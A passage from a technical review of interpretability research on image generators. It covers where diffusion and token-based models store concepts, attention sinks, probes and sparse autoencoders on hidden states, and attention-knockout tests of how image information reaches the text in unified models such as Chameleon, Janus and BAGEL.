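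The swap worked in all three models, but the location of the knowledge varied. It was concentrated in a narrow set of blocks in SANA and spread more widely in PixArt-α. In FLUX.1, swapping a few blocks removed copyrighted characters, celebrities and famous places more easily than animals. The number of blocks needed also varied within a category. In PixArt-α, swapping four of the 28 blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style took around twelve.

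The contribution score finds useful blocks, though not always the best ones. On PixArt-α, Zarei and colleagues also tried every group of six neighbouring blocks. The best group lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six highest-scoring blocks, which did not have to be neighbours. Attention is therefore a quick way to find candidate blocks, but confirming them requires an intervention.

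Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models*, looked for the layers that control written words, such as the lettering on a sign. They ran a diffusion model on a prompt that specified a word to be written in the picture, and saved the keys and values of the text tokens in every attention layer. They then ran it on the same prompt with a different word, replacing the text keys and values in one layer at a time with the saved ones. They used a text-recognition program to check which word appeared in the picture.

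| Model | How the prompt reaches the image | Attention layers | Layers that control written text | Share of the model's parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SDXL | Cross-attention | 70 | 3 (layers 55, 56 and 57) | 0.61% |
| DeepFloyd IF | Cross-attention whose keys and values also include image positions | 22 | 1 (layer 17) | 0.21% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Joint attention | 24 | 1 (layer 10) | 0.23% |

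These layers are quite specialised. When Staniszewski and colleagues patched in a prompt that changed both the scene and the word, the background stayed closer to the original scene.

However, "control" slightly overstates the result for Stable Diffusion 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the letters in its unpatched pictures matched the original word at 0.54 and the replacement at 0.23, which is above zero because unrelated words often share letters. Patching layer 10 changed the scores to 0.27 and 0.33. The patch largely removed the old word, but the new one appeared less clearly than the old one had.

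These results give a baseline for transfer to other designs. In every diffusion model tested with a prompt swap or a similar patch, a minority of the layers had a large effect on a given concept, but the location of those layers did not carry over between models. Layer numbers did not transfer even from SDXL to Stable Diffusion 3, which came from the same company, so they are no guide to GPT-4o.

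### Word maps under joint attention

Joint attention makes word maps harder to average because the words compete with the image positions for attention, and the words' total share varies from layer to layer.

Suppose an image position in one layer gives 20% of its attention to the prompt, including 5% to "orange". In another layer, it gives only 2% to the prompt, including 1% to "orange". The average raw weight for "orange" is 3%, mostly from the first layer. If a researcher instead rescales the weights so that the prompt words add up to 100% in each layer, "orange" gets 25% in the first layer and 50% in the second. The second layer now contributes twice as much to the map as the first, although hardly any attention goes to the prompt there.

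Zarei and colleagues' contribution score partly avoids this problem because it measures how much each word adds to the image position. But in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, word positions also pick up information from the image, so a bright region in the map could still mean that the image is retrieving that information and not the word's meaning.

Methods that intervene on the prompt also need changes, because the text vectors differ from layer to layer. Staniszewski and colleagues point out that a researcher can feed a new prompt directly into one layer of SDXL, but in Stable Diffusion 3 must take the replacement from the same layer of a second run. Zarei and colleagues did much the same in FLUX.1, running the two prompts in parallel and copying the text states from one run to the other.

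Prompt-to-prompt, an editing method developed on cross-attention models, worked poorly on Stable Diffusion 3. In Staniszewski and colleagues' tests on simple signs, the standard version scored 0.31 for the new lettering. A version that did not change the image's own keys scored 0.90, but it altered the rest of the picture much more, reducing structural similarity to the original from 0.82 to 0.58.

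Word maps can still be useful in models with joint attention. Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which FLUX.1's attention maps located the named objects well. But a map from FLUX.1 needs more checking than one from Stable Diffusion before anyone can treat it as a record of a word's effect.

### Attention sinks

Attention can also concentrate on a position for reasons that have little to do with its content. Softmax makes each position's attention weights sum to one, so the weight must be assigned somewhere even when no other position contains useful information. A position that regularly receives this surplus weight is called an attention sink. In language models, the sink is usually at the start of the sequence.

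*Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compared sinks in two open diffusion transformers, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, and in the 2-billion-parameter version of Infinity. The comparison used 1,618 prompts, 553 from GenEval and 1,065 from DPG-Bench, a benchmark with longer and denser descriptions.

For one head, the attention that position j receives is the average of its weights over all N positions:

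Āⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ Aᵢⱼ

Position j is a sink if Āⱼ is more than τ times the mean over all positions, which is 1/N because each row of weights adds up to one. FLUX.1 has 512 text positions and 4,096 image positions for a 1024×1024 picture, so the mean is about 0.02%. Li and colleagues set τ to 10 for the diffusion models, so a sink in FLUX.1 receives at least 0.2% of the attention. They set τ to 100 for Infinity. This stricter threshold can only reduce the number of sinks in Infinity, so it does not explain the higher figure they found there.

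| | FLUX.1 | Z-Image | Infinity-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads in which the first position is the top sink | 0.32% | 0.47% | 37.52% |
| Where the most concentrated heads are | Layers 39 to 47 | Mainly one head in layer 2 | Around layers 27 to 30 |
| Sinks in the image region, early and late in generation | 41% and 50% | 7% and 13% | 81% and 90% (a different score, for finer scales) |
| Change in scores after discouraging attention to sinks | −0.19% | −0.36% | −2.79% |
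| Change after setting the sinks' value vectors to zero | −0.71% | −0.58% | −5.45% |
| Change after removing 50 sink heads | −4.19% | −2.36% | −6.56% |

The last three rows average the change in four automatic measures of picture quality and fit to the prompt.

In each model, a sink dominated only about 3 to 5% of heads, and these were nearly the same heads for both sets of prompts, with correlations above 0.98. As with concepts, the designs shared this concentration but differed in the depth at which it occurred.

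The positions of the sinks differ much more between models. Infinity has the first-position sink familiar from language models, but the two diffusion models almost never have one. Their sinks tend to be at particular text positions, at the boundary between text and image, or in a corner of the image.

Infinity's first position holds the entire first grid, a single token that represents the whole picture, and every later token can attend to it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their count cannot distinguish a true attention sink from the effects of the token's role and visibility. The count therefore does not establish that autoregressive image generators have the same attention sinks as language models.

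Their removal experiment suggests that the role matters a lot. Removing the first token from the first scale onwards lowered Infinity's GenEval score from 64.6 to 11.4, while removing it only from the fourth scale onwards gave a score of 62.9. By then, the later grids apparently contained most of what GenEval tests, although the score on the longer DPG-Bench prompts still fell from 81.8 to 73.9. In FLUX.1, removing three of the main sink positions for the entire run lowered GenEval only from 67.1 to 64.8.

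A model that generates tokens in reading order has no such summary token. Its first image token covers one small patch in the top left corner, and the first token of the sequence belongs to the prompt or marks its start. Infinity's result therefore doesn't predict where the sinks in Emu3 or Janus would be, or what removing them would do.

The shift in attention towards image positions during generation is also harder to interpret in Infinity than in the diffusion models. In the diffusion models, every position exists from the start, so the shift reflects a real change in attention. In Infinity, the fine grids do not exist until late in the run, so some movement towards finer scales may be automatic.

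Removing the sink heads did more damage than interfering with the sinks, but removing any 50 heads does some damage. In Li and colleagues' control on Z-Image, scores fell by 2.36% without the 50 most concentrated heads, 1.84% without 50 random ones, and 1.60% without the 50 least concentrated. The sink heads were somewhat more important than average, but removing 50 random heads caused most of the same loss.

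The main problem with sinks in word maps is that they can make words look more influential than they are. The eighth text position is the top sink in 13% of FLUX.1's heads, so whichever word is there will stand out in a map of raw attention. The last of the 512 text positions is the top sink in another 6%, even though an ordinary prompt leaves only padding there.

Ignoring a fixed list of positions would not be enough, because the sinks move around much more with long prompts. In FLUX.1, the share of heads whose top sink varied widely between prompts rose from 7% on GenEval's short prompts to 92% on DPG-Bench's long ones. Weighting attention by the value vectors, as the contribution score does, is probably the better correction. Setting the value vectors to zero at the sinks hardly changed the diffusion models' scores, so the sinks seem to pass on little that the picture needs.

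### LoCo and next-scale generation

Jiang and colleagues took the prompt-swap approach from diffusion transformers to Infinity in October 2026. Their method, LoCo, ranks combinations of a layer ℓ, a scale s and a position p within that scale's grid. For a concept that covers the tokens in a set C, the score is

S(ℓ, s, p) = ‖ [ Σⱼ aₚⱼ⁽¹⁾vⱼ⁽¹⁾ ; … ; Σⱼ aₚⱼ⁽ᴴ⁾vⱼ⁽ᴴ⁾ ] ‖

where each sum runs over the tokens j in C, and the semicolons mean that the H heads' outputs are joined end to end. This is nearly the same as Zarei and colleagues' score, with two differences. It omits the output matrix, and it keeps the scales and positions separate instead of averaging over the whole picture.

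Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompts and took the top 5% of combinations. They then gave Infinity's cross-attention a neutral prompt at those combinations only, replacing "the Batman" with "a person", for example. They ran the same test on a random 5% and the 5% with the lowest scores, using 500 prompts. They used CLIP to measure how well the pictures matched the concept and the background.

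| Where Infinity received the neutral prompt | Match to the concept | Match to the background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| Lowest-scoring 5% | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| Random 5% | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| Highest-scoring 5% | 0.185 | 0.311 |

This is good evidence that the score finds places where Infinity uses the concept's name. The random control shows that swapping at a random 5% of places does not have the same effect. However, there is no figure for a run with the neutral prompt everywhere, so it is hard to tell how much of the concept remained at 0.185.

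The table shows that swapping prompts at random places harmed the background far more than the targeted swap did. This is unexpected because the neutral prompt describes the same background as the original. Perhaps switching between two prompts at scattered positions disrupts the whole picture. If so, part of the random swap's effect on the concept may also come from this disruption.

The targeted swap also degrades ordinary images, despite the background score. Jiang and colleagues applied swaps aimed at nudity to the 8-billion-parameter Infinity and generated pictures for 10,000 ordinary captions. FID rose from 29.3 to 52.4, and the CLIP score for fit to the captions fell from 31.4 to 28.0. Retraining the model at the selected places, which is an erasure method, caused almost no such degradation. Either the top 5% of places also matter for other content, or the swap pushes Infinity into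 states that did not occur in training.

The selected places were highly consistent across seeds and prompts for the same concept. Overlap, measured as shared places divided by all places in either set, averaged 90% between two random seeds across four concepts. It was 84% between two prompts for the same concept and 4.4% between different concepts. Two random selections of 5% of the places would overlap by about 2.6%, so different concepts shared hardly more places than expected by chance.

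The agreement between seeds is surprisingly high, because LoCo's places include positions in the picture, and a new seed can put Batman on the left instead of the right. Either the subjects were nearly always in the same part of the frame, or the ranking depends mostly on layer and scale. Jiang and colleagues report that 94.7% of the targeted signal falls within the first two scales, which points to the second explanation. But those scales contain far fewer than 5% of all positions, so most of the selected positions must contribute very little. Swapping the prompt at those two scales alone would be a simple way to check.

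If it worked, the result would resemble the finding that diffusion models form the layout before the details. It would also go further, since Infinity would largely determine which character to draw while the image is still only a few tokens.

Jiang and colleagues report similar figures for HunyuanImage-3.0. These cannot serve as a second case, because the *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* describes a design with neither the scales nor the cross-attention that LoCo needs.

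Infinity is the only token model in both the sink study and the LoCo study. The LoCo result shows that concepts can stay concentrated when a model predicts tokens instead of removing noise. But Infinity keeps Stable Diffusion's cross-attention, so the result may not hold for a generator built into a language model.

### Adapting the maps to reading-order and hybrid models

LlamaGen, Emu3 and Janus have attention weights between image positions and words, so anyone can draw a DAAM-style map for them. Copying the method directly would give misleading maps because of how these models generate images.

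A causal mask makes words look more important at the top of the picture. Janus generates 576 image tokens, so with a 20-token prompt, the first image position can attend to 21 positions, including itself, and the last can attend to 596. If attention were spread evenly, each word would get 4.8% at the first position and 0.17% at the last. The map would fade by a factor of 28 from top to bottom even though the word's influence hadn't changed. Rescaling the weights over the words removes this fading but has the drawback already described for joint attention.

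The map also has to be shifted by one position, because in these models the hidden state that predicts a token belongs to the position before it. The attention used to predict the first patch of a row is therefore at the last patch of the row above.

An attention map may also miss most of an object. If larger models continue an object from the tokens already there, as Zhou and colleagues' simplified transformer does, "orange" might attract attention where the orange begins and much less over the rest of it. The rest would be dim because the model was continuing from its own output, even though the word had still caused it indirectly. Attention knockout could test this by blocking attention to the word only after the first few tokens of the orange. If the model still generated a whole orange, the word's map would be a poor guide to what the word had caused.

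Attention maps should be easier to interpret in BAGEL. Attention within the image is two-way, so the maps don't fade from top to bottom, and averaging them over denoising steps makes sense. BAGEL's word vectors also stay fixed during denoising, so its word maps should be cleaner than FLUX.1's, although attention is still split between words and image patches.

Prompt swaps should also be simple in BAGEL, which stores the prompt's keys and values separately for each layer. Some layers probably matter much more than others, as they do in many designs. There is no good basis for guessing which ones, because in Braun and colleagues' experiment with inserted words, the layers that mattered were at very different depths in different hybrids.

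Concepts may plausibly be concentrated in a few layers of a closed generator too, but nobody outside the company can check, because this has no obvious effect on finished pictures. Tang and colleagues' findings about faults are more useful because anyone can ask GPT-4o for two similar animals, or for a red cube beside a blue one, and count how often the features or colours end up in the wrong place. A high error rate would show that the closed system shares the fault, but not that the cause is the same, since a model could mix up two colours through its text encoder, attention or training data.

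## What probes and sparse autoencoders read from hidden states

Attention maps show where the words of a prompt influenced a picture, but many properties of the picture, such as how far away each object is, need not correspond to any word. Researchers look for these properties in the hidden states instead. In Stable Diffusion, simple probes recover a scene's layout long before it is visible in the picture, and changing the states changes the layout. Results from other designs are harder to interpret, partly because a network can hold information that it does not use.

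### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, looked for scene geometry in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on flat pictures without depth measurements. They generated 1,000 pictures in 15 denoising steps each and kept 617, after discarding unsuitable ones such as corrupted pictures and art with no depth. To label each finished picture, one existing vision model estimated the depth at every pixel and another outlined the main object.

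The probe for the main object is a single matrix W, which turns the hidden state hₚ at each position p into two probabilities:

softmax(W·hₚ) = (main object, background)

The depth probe is even simpler, a weighted sum of the numbers in hₚ. Chen and colleagues trained a new pair of probes for every self-attention layer and every step, using 246 pictures, and tested them on the other 371. They scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two shapes share, divided by the sum of their areas. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

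| Where the hidden states came from | Outline at step 5 (higher is better) | Outline at step 15 | Depth error at step 5 (lower is better) | Depth error at step 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion's denoising network | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Its autoencoder, given the same latents | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| A denoising network with random weights (best result) | – | 0.30 | – | 0.95 |

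The probes were nearly at their best by step 5, when the decoded picture was still mostly noise. The depth-estimating model failed on the half-finished pictures until step 11. The probes scored low when the weights were random, which shows that they depended on what Stable Diffusion had learned.

To test whether the model uses this information, Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. Keeping the prompt and starting noise the same, they then adjusted the hidden states, in the first five steps only, until the probe's output matched the shifted outline. Across 1,855 edited pictures, the median overlap between the main object and the shifted outline was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the unedited pictures. A similar edit to the depth map reduced the error against the new map from 1.02 to 0.63.

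The objects moved towards places that the researchers had chosen. This is strong evidence that the model uses these states, because an edit that merely disturbed the network would be unlikely to move the objects there. Edits in later steps could not move the objects effectively, which fits the usual finding that layout settles early.

### Layout and detail in Stable Diffusion 3.5

A similar pattern appears in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later diffusion model with a transformer and joint attention, which Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) studied in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to answer questions about the finished picture from hidden states partway through generation, instead of training a separate probe for each property. A small convolutional network compresses the states at all the image positions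 into 64 vectors, which replace 64 tokens inside the language model. They used about 2.5 million questions and answers from 500,000 pictures for training.

A separate reader of this kind was trained for each of steps 6, 13 and 21 out of 28. At all three steps, the reader answered more accurately than a larger vision-language model that was given the picture decoded at that step. The reader's accuracy was low when it received no hidden states or states from a different picture, so it was not answering from the questions alone.

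The reader's accuracy on details that the prompt specified hardly changed between steps. Among details that the prompt left open, the reader could already answer questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint at step 6 and improved little after that, but it improved much more on texture, clothing and colour.

Surprisingly, accuracy on the number of objects rose most between steps 13 and 21, later than accuracy on colour, which rose most between steps 6 and 13. Counting may be harder for the reader, so the number could be settled before the reader can recover it. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the number would settle before the colour in BAGEL if someone swapped "three oranges" for "five lemons" partway through.

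Yamamoto and colleagues also used the reader to steer Stable Diffusion, by training a small adjustment to the model's weights that made the reader more likely to give a chosen answer. With a strict limit on how much the rest of the picture could change, this produced the chosen attribute in 41% of cases, compared with 17% for an existing method called Concept Sliders. With a looser limit, the figures were 81% and 76%. So the states are closely connected to the final picture. But the reader is a large language model and can work out an answer from scattered clues, so its success does not show that the information has the simple linear form that Chen and colleagues found.

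### Sparse autoencoders in FLUX.1

A probe can find only a property that somebody has already chosen and labelled. A sparse autoencoder looks for properties without labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state x from a few entries in a large dictionary:

e = TopK(W_enc·x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec·e + b_dec

The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry's vector by its score and adds the results to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training reduces the squared error between x̂ and the original state x. Researchers hope that allowing so few entries will make each one represent something recognisable. In an invented example, the state for a patch of a red hat might be about 2.1 × "hat" + 0.8 × "red", plus some smaller terms.

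In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that can generate a picture in one step. They trained the main autoencoder on image states at double-stream block 18, about halfway through the model's parameters. Its dictionary had 64,000 entries, of which 64 could be active at once.

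At first, more than 99% of the sparse autoencoder's entries were dead, meaning that they almost never became active. Most of the variation in FLUX.1's states lies along a few dozen directions, and the useful entries were concentrated in those. Rescaling the states so that every direction varied equally brought the share of dead entries below 30%. A method that works on language models can therefore fail on an image generator until it is adapted to the distribution of that generator's states.

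To judge the dictionary entries, Shabalin and colleagues showed a vision-language model the pictures that activated each entry most strongly, with the active areas marked in blue. The model described what the areas had in common, then scored how well the description fitted individual pictures. Dictionary entries generally scored better than single neurons, though a few neurons scored extremely well.

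A second type of dictionary, made from actual hidden states instead of learned vectors, scored about the same. But when the researchers looked at the entries, they found that the learned dictionary had more entries for concrete objects, such as hats and faces, while the other mostly captured colours, textures and regions.

Adding an entry's vector to the states in part of a picture often produced the matching feature, but only if the prompt already suggested something similar. An entry for anime style had an effect with the prompt "A cartoon" but not with "A person". Subtracting entries could remove only small details. One possible reason for these limits is that the dictionary came from states at pure noise, while the steered pictures took seven steps to generate, most of which start from less noisy latents.

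The earlier sparse autoencoders that Shabalin and colleagues review were trained on hidden states from diffusion models and image encoders, not from discrete-token or hybrid generators. Applying the method to those generators would raise new problems. In LlamaGen or Janus, the state at each image position reflects the current token and is also used to predict the next one, so a dictionary entry that becomes active at the edge of an orange might describe either the current patch or the next. In BAGEL, the states change with the noise level, so a dictionary trained at one level might work poorly at another.

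### Image categories in LlamaGen

Probes have found much weaker information about picture content in a discrete-token model. In *Understand Before You Generate*, Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied LlamaGen-B, the smallest LlamaGen, which normally receives an ImageNet category before generating 256 tokens. They replaced the category with the empty condition used for guidance, so that the probes could not pick it up from the model's input. They then trained linear probes to identify a picture's category from the hidden state after layer 6, at eight positions along the sequence.

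Accuracy was very low at the early positions, rose as more of the picture became available, and fell after position 192. The paper reports an overall accuracy of 21%. Guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would give 0.1%, so the states contain information about the category, but additional training objectives raised accuracy to 55%.

The causal mask explains the poor start. After 32 tokens, the model has processed only the top two rows of a 16×16 grid, which in many photographs show sky or a wall. Either could appear in a picture of a dog or a bicycle, and later tokens cannot change the states at these positions. In Stable Diffusion, by contrast, the state for the top left corner can use information from the whole picture at every step.

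But the mask does not explain the fall after position 192, when the model has processed three quarters of the picture. Yue and colleagues found that LlamaGen attends mainly to the condition and neighbouring tokens. Neighbouring tokens are usually the best predictors of the next patch, so next-token training does little to make the model keep the category in every later state. The tokenizer also makes learning harder, because two slightly different views of the same picture can produce completely different tokens.

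The additional objectives addressed these problems. Yue and colleagues randomly blocked some of the model's attention links during training, and trained it to produce similar states at different positions and for different views of the same picture. Image quality also improved, with FID falling from 31.4 to 26.6 after 50 epochs. The trained model still generates tokens one at a time in reading order, so weak category information is not an unavoidable result of this design, and a company could have trained a closed generator to avoid it. The better image quality does not prove that category information helps the model generate images, because the added objectives could have improved the two separately.

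The empty condition also limits what the low score can show, because LlamaGen normally receives the category and doesn't have to recognise it from the tokens. The probe measured how well the model can identify what a partial picture shows, which is different from how well it represents something it has been asked to draw.

These results also don't show that Stable Diffusion has richer hidden states than LlamaGen, because the two studies tested for different things. Chen and colleagues used each position's state to recover the depth at that position, while Yue and colleagues used one position's state to recover the category of the whole picture. A fairer comparison would train depth probes on LlamaGen, with separate probes for patches already generated and patches still to come. If its hidden states predicted the depth of future patches better than the visible tokens alone did, that would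 suggest the model had partly determined the layout in advance.

### Generation features and understanding features

*What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the features a unified model uses to generate images can preserve more detail than those it uses to understand them. The study compared the two kinds of features in six unified models, including BAGEL and Janus-Pro, using 2,084 pairs of pictures that differ in one small respect, such as an object's colour or the number of objects.

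For each pair, they encoded both pictures with the model's generation encoder and brought the features to a 16×16 grid, then did the same with its understanding encoder. At each cell, they measured the change as one minus the cosine similarity of the two pictures' features. They averaged this over every 2×2 window and took the largest average as ρ.

A large ρ could simply mean that many pixels had changed, so Ru and colleagues also made a control for each pair. This was a version of the original picture with, for example, altered brightness or contrast in the same region. It changed the pixels by the same amount but did not change what the picture showed. The corrected response and the gap are:

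C = log ρ(edit) − log ρ(control)

gap = C(generation) − C(understanding)

Because these are logarithms, a gap can also be written as a ratio. BAGEL's gap for attributes is 0.468, and e^0.468 is about 1.6, so the generation features changed about 1.6 times as much as the understanding features when each is measured against its own control.

| What differs between the pictures | BAGEL: generation, understanding | BAGEL: gap (as a ratio) | Janus-Pro: generation, understanding | Janus-Pro: gap (as a ratio) |
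| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | 0.764, 0.297 | 0.468 (1.6) | 1.095, 0.293 | 0.803 (2.2) |
| Object | 0.667, 0.364 | 0.303 (1.4) | 1.088, 0.361 | 0.727 (2.1) |
| Count | 0.473, 0.325 | 0.148 (1.2) | 1.006, 0.676 | 0.330 (1.4) |
| Relation | 0.418, 0.180 | 0.238 (1.3) | 0.711, 0.222 | 0.489 (1.6) |

The gap was positive for every model and every type of change. In BAGEL, 33% of attribute edits produced a strong response only in the generation features, and 2% did so only in the understanding features. For count edits, the figures were 9% and 7%.

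For BAGEL and Janus-Pro, the features come from before the transformer, although the paper's title suggests that the models learned this from generating pictures. BAGEL's generation features are latents from the frozen FLUX.1 autoencoder, and Janus-Pro's are entries from its codebook. Both models take their understanding features from SigLIP. The gaps therefore show that encoders trained for reconstruction preserve more local detail than SigLIP does, as Janus's developers had argued. They don't measure the transformer's hidden states. A large change in the features also does not guarantee that a simple probe could identify what changed.

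Ru and colleagues then cut each picture into a 64×64 grid of blocks and rearranged them in a fixed order before encoding. The gap shrank in every case, for example from 0.468 to 0.116 for attributes in BAGEL. They take this as evidence that the gap depends on spatial organisation. Part of the drop may come from the measure, because rearranging the blocks scatters an edit across the picture, while ρ records only the strongest response in one small window. The controls went through the same rearrangement, which should correct for some of this.

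BAGEL can be trained to use its generation features when answering questions about pictures. After training with new attention modules that retrieve a compressed version of these features, its score on VStar-Bench, a test of small visual details, rose from 36.7% to 47.1%. Ordinary training on the same data raised it to only 39.3%. The generation encoder had preserved useful detail that BAGEL was not using to answer questions.

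### Readable information that a model may not use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compared readability and use in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They studied whether learning from pictures changes how a model solves text-only problems. In the main spatial task, the model follows written directions and decides whether they lead back to the starting point. In the control task, it evaluates logical expressions made of words such as "True" and "and".

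For each model they calculated a direction v from the average representation of images to that of text, and removed some or all of it from the hidden state h:

v = (μ_text − μ_image) / ‖μ_text − μ_image‖

h ← h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, the state no longer has a component along v. They also used the single number h·v as a probe to distinguish the spatial questions from the logical ones. The table shows the results for Chameleon and BAGEL, and for Qwen3-VL, which interprets images but does not generate them.

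| Model and layers | Accuracy of the probe along v | Compared with probes along random directions | Effect of removing v |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 100% | About one standard deviation higher at most | Spatial accuracy fell by 27.6 points, logic rose by 5.6 |
| BAGEL's understanding path, layers 25 to 27 | 70% to 74% | 1.3 to 2.7 standard deviations higher | No reliable difference between spatial and control tasks |
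| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 54% | 1.5 standard deviations lower | Accuracy on questions about coloured objects fell by 75.7 points, logic rose by 2.0 |

In Chameleon, the direction the probe read also affected the model's answers. In BAGEL, the probe worked fairly well, but removing the same direction did not selectively damage spatial reasoning. In Qwen3-VL, the probe did worse than a probe along a typical random direction, yet removing the direction nearly destroyed performance on one spatial task. The probe's accuracy was therefore a poor guide to whether a model used the direction.

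The BAGEL result doesn't establish a complete absence of effect, because Zhang and colleagues removed only 30% of the component along v in this test and 50% in another version, whereas they removed all of it in Chameleon. Removing 16 directions at once from BAGEL's understanding path lowered accuracy by 19.7 points on spatial tasks and 32.3 points on the controls, so spatial information there may be mixed with information that BAGEL also needs for other tasks.

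Distinguishing two kinds of question is also a crude test, because they use different vocabulary. A probe that used the entire hidden state could separate them almost perfectly at any layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a better test on the navigation questions alone, using probes for where the directions ended up. Probes identified whether the endpoint was ahead of or behind the start 82.5% of the time in BAGEL (layer 27) and 84.2% of the time in Chameleon (layer 5), compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Spatial information was about equally readable in the two models, even though removing v had very different effects on them.

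Chameleon's accuracy on the navigation task fell from 42.0% to 14.4%, but a model that had only lost track of position could still get about half of these yes-or-no questions right by guessing. The edit must have made Chameleon consistently wrong or stopped it from giving usable answers. Since accuracy on the logical questions did not fall, the damage was specific to something in the navigation task, but that may not have been the spatial information.

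BAGEL did respond to a different direction, calculated from the states at its image-generation positions. Partly removing it lowered accuracy on spatial tasks by 16.8 points more than on the controls. But at the same strength, the edit lowered the score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, by 53.6 points, so the direction is hardly specific to spatial tasks. All these tests used only text, and nobody has shown that either model uses these directions to arrange objects in a picture.

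Matching probe results are weak evidence that two generators work in the same way. Suppose a depth probe worked as well on BAGEL as on Stable Diffusion. Depth is closely related to an object's size, sharpness and position in the frame, so it may be readable in almost any network that represents pictures well. A match would therefore be likely whether or not BAGEL used depth to draw. If depth were readable in every open design, a closed generator's hidden states would probably contain it too, but this would reveal little about how that generator makes pictures.

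Repeating Chen and colleagues' intervention would be more informative. In BAGEL, a researcher could edit the states at the image positions while the noise level is high and check whether the main object moves to the chosen location. In LlamaGen or Janus, the edit would have to come before the model starts generating the object.

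## Interventions on the exchange between image and text

A unified model uses information from images when it writes about them, and information from text when it generates images. Researchers have tested both directions by blocking attention or replacing hidden states, which gives better evidence of what a model uses than a probe does. Open models differ a great deal. In Chameleon, most of the image information used in the text passes through one token, while in Janus it comes from many. Predicting which pattern a closed system has would require knowing what causes the difference, and two studies suggest different causes.

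### How pictures reach the text

*The Narrow Gate* (Serra, Ortu et al., 2024) compares how six models use an image when they caption it or answer a question about it. Chameleon and Emu3 were trained on text and images together from the start. The other four were built from pretrained language models; Janus and VILA-U can generate both images and text, while LLaVA and Pixtral generate only text. In every test the image came before the text, so the results concern image understanding, not image generation.

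Serra and colleagues needed a single Emu3 model that could both generate and interpret images, so they fine-tuned the image-generation version, Emu3-Gen, on 37,500 samples of questions and captions and 150,000 visual instruction samples. Their Emu3 results may not hold for the official Emu3-Chat.

They first measured how separate text and images are inside the models by computing the cosine similarity between text and image states for 10,000 captioned pictures. The similarity is 1 if two states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Chameleon it stayed below 0.10 in every layer. In Emu3 it started at 0.2 and fell to 0, while in LLaVA it rose from 0.2 to 0.5. When a clustering program grouped the states, every cluster in Chameleon and Emu3 contained only text or only images, while the clusters in the later layers of the other four models were mixed.

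A special token marks the end of each image, and it can collect information from all the image tokens before it. To see whether the text attends to this token, Serra and colleagues gave the models 10,000 animal pictures, each followed by "This animal is a". Between layers 2 and 6 of Chameleon's 7-billion-parameter version, the end-of-image token received 40% to 50% of the text's attention to the picture. In Emu3, it received more than 30% to 40% after layer 10. In LLaVA, it received 10% to 20% in the first half of the network and less than 10% after that.

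A token can attract attention without holding anything useful, as attention sinks do, so they also checked what the states contained. For each picture i, they found the k = 30 pictures with the most similar states at a given position and layer, Nᵢ, and counted how many were also in Gᵢ, the set of pictures with the same ImageNet label:

overlap = (1/nk) Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Gᵢ|

Here n is the number of pictures. With 100 kinds of animal in equal numbers, the overlap expected by chance would be about 0.01. The overlap at the end-of-image token rose above 0.4 in Chameleon and 0.25 in Emu3, and stayed high. Chameleon's last image token received up to 86% of the attention in later layers, but its overlap was near zero. The ordinary image tokens in both models held category information in the early layers and gradually lost it after layer 10. In LLaVA, the image tokens kept an overlap above 0.4 throughout.

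### Blocking and replacing the end-of-image token

Serra and colleagues then used attention knockout on 2,000 examples from each of several datasets. In one version, they stopped the text from attending to the end-of-image token. In the other, they blocked the image tokens but not the end-of-image token. The table gives caption scores on COCO and accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures.

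| Model | Captions, nothing blocked | Captions, end-of-image token blocked | Captions, image tokens blocked | Questions, nothing blocked | Questions, end-of-image token blocked | Questions, image tokens blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chameleon-7B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Emu3 (fine-tuned) | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Janus | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
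| VILA-U | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| LLaVA | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Pixtral | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 |

Chameleon could hardly write a caption without the end-of-image token. The larger Chameleon did even worse, with its score falling from 0.47 to 0.01. The other models, apart from Emu3, lost almost nothing. Janus's end-of-image token also contains plenty of category information, but the model does not use it.

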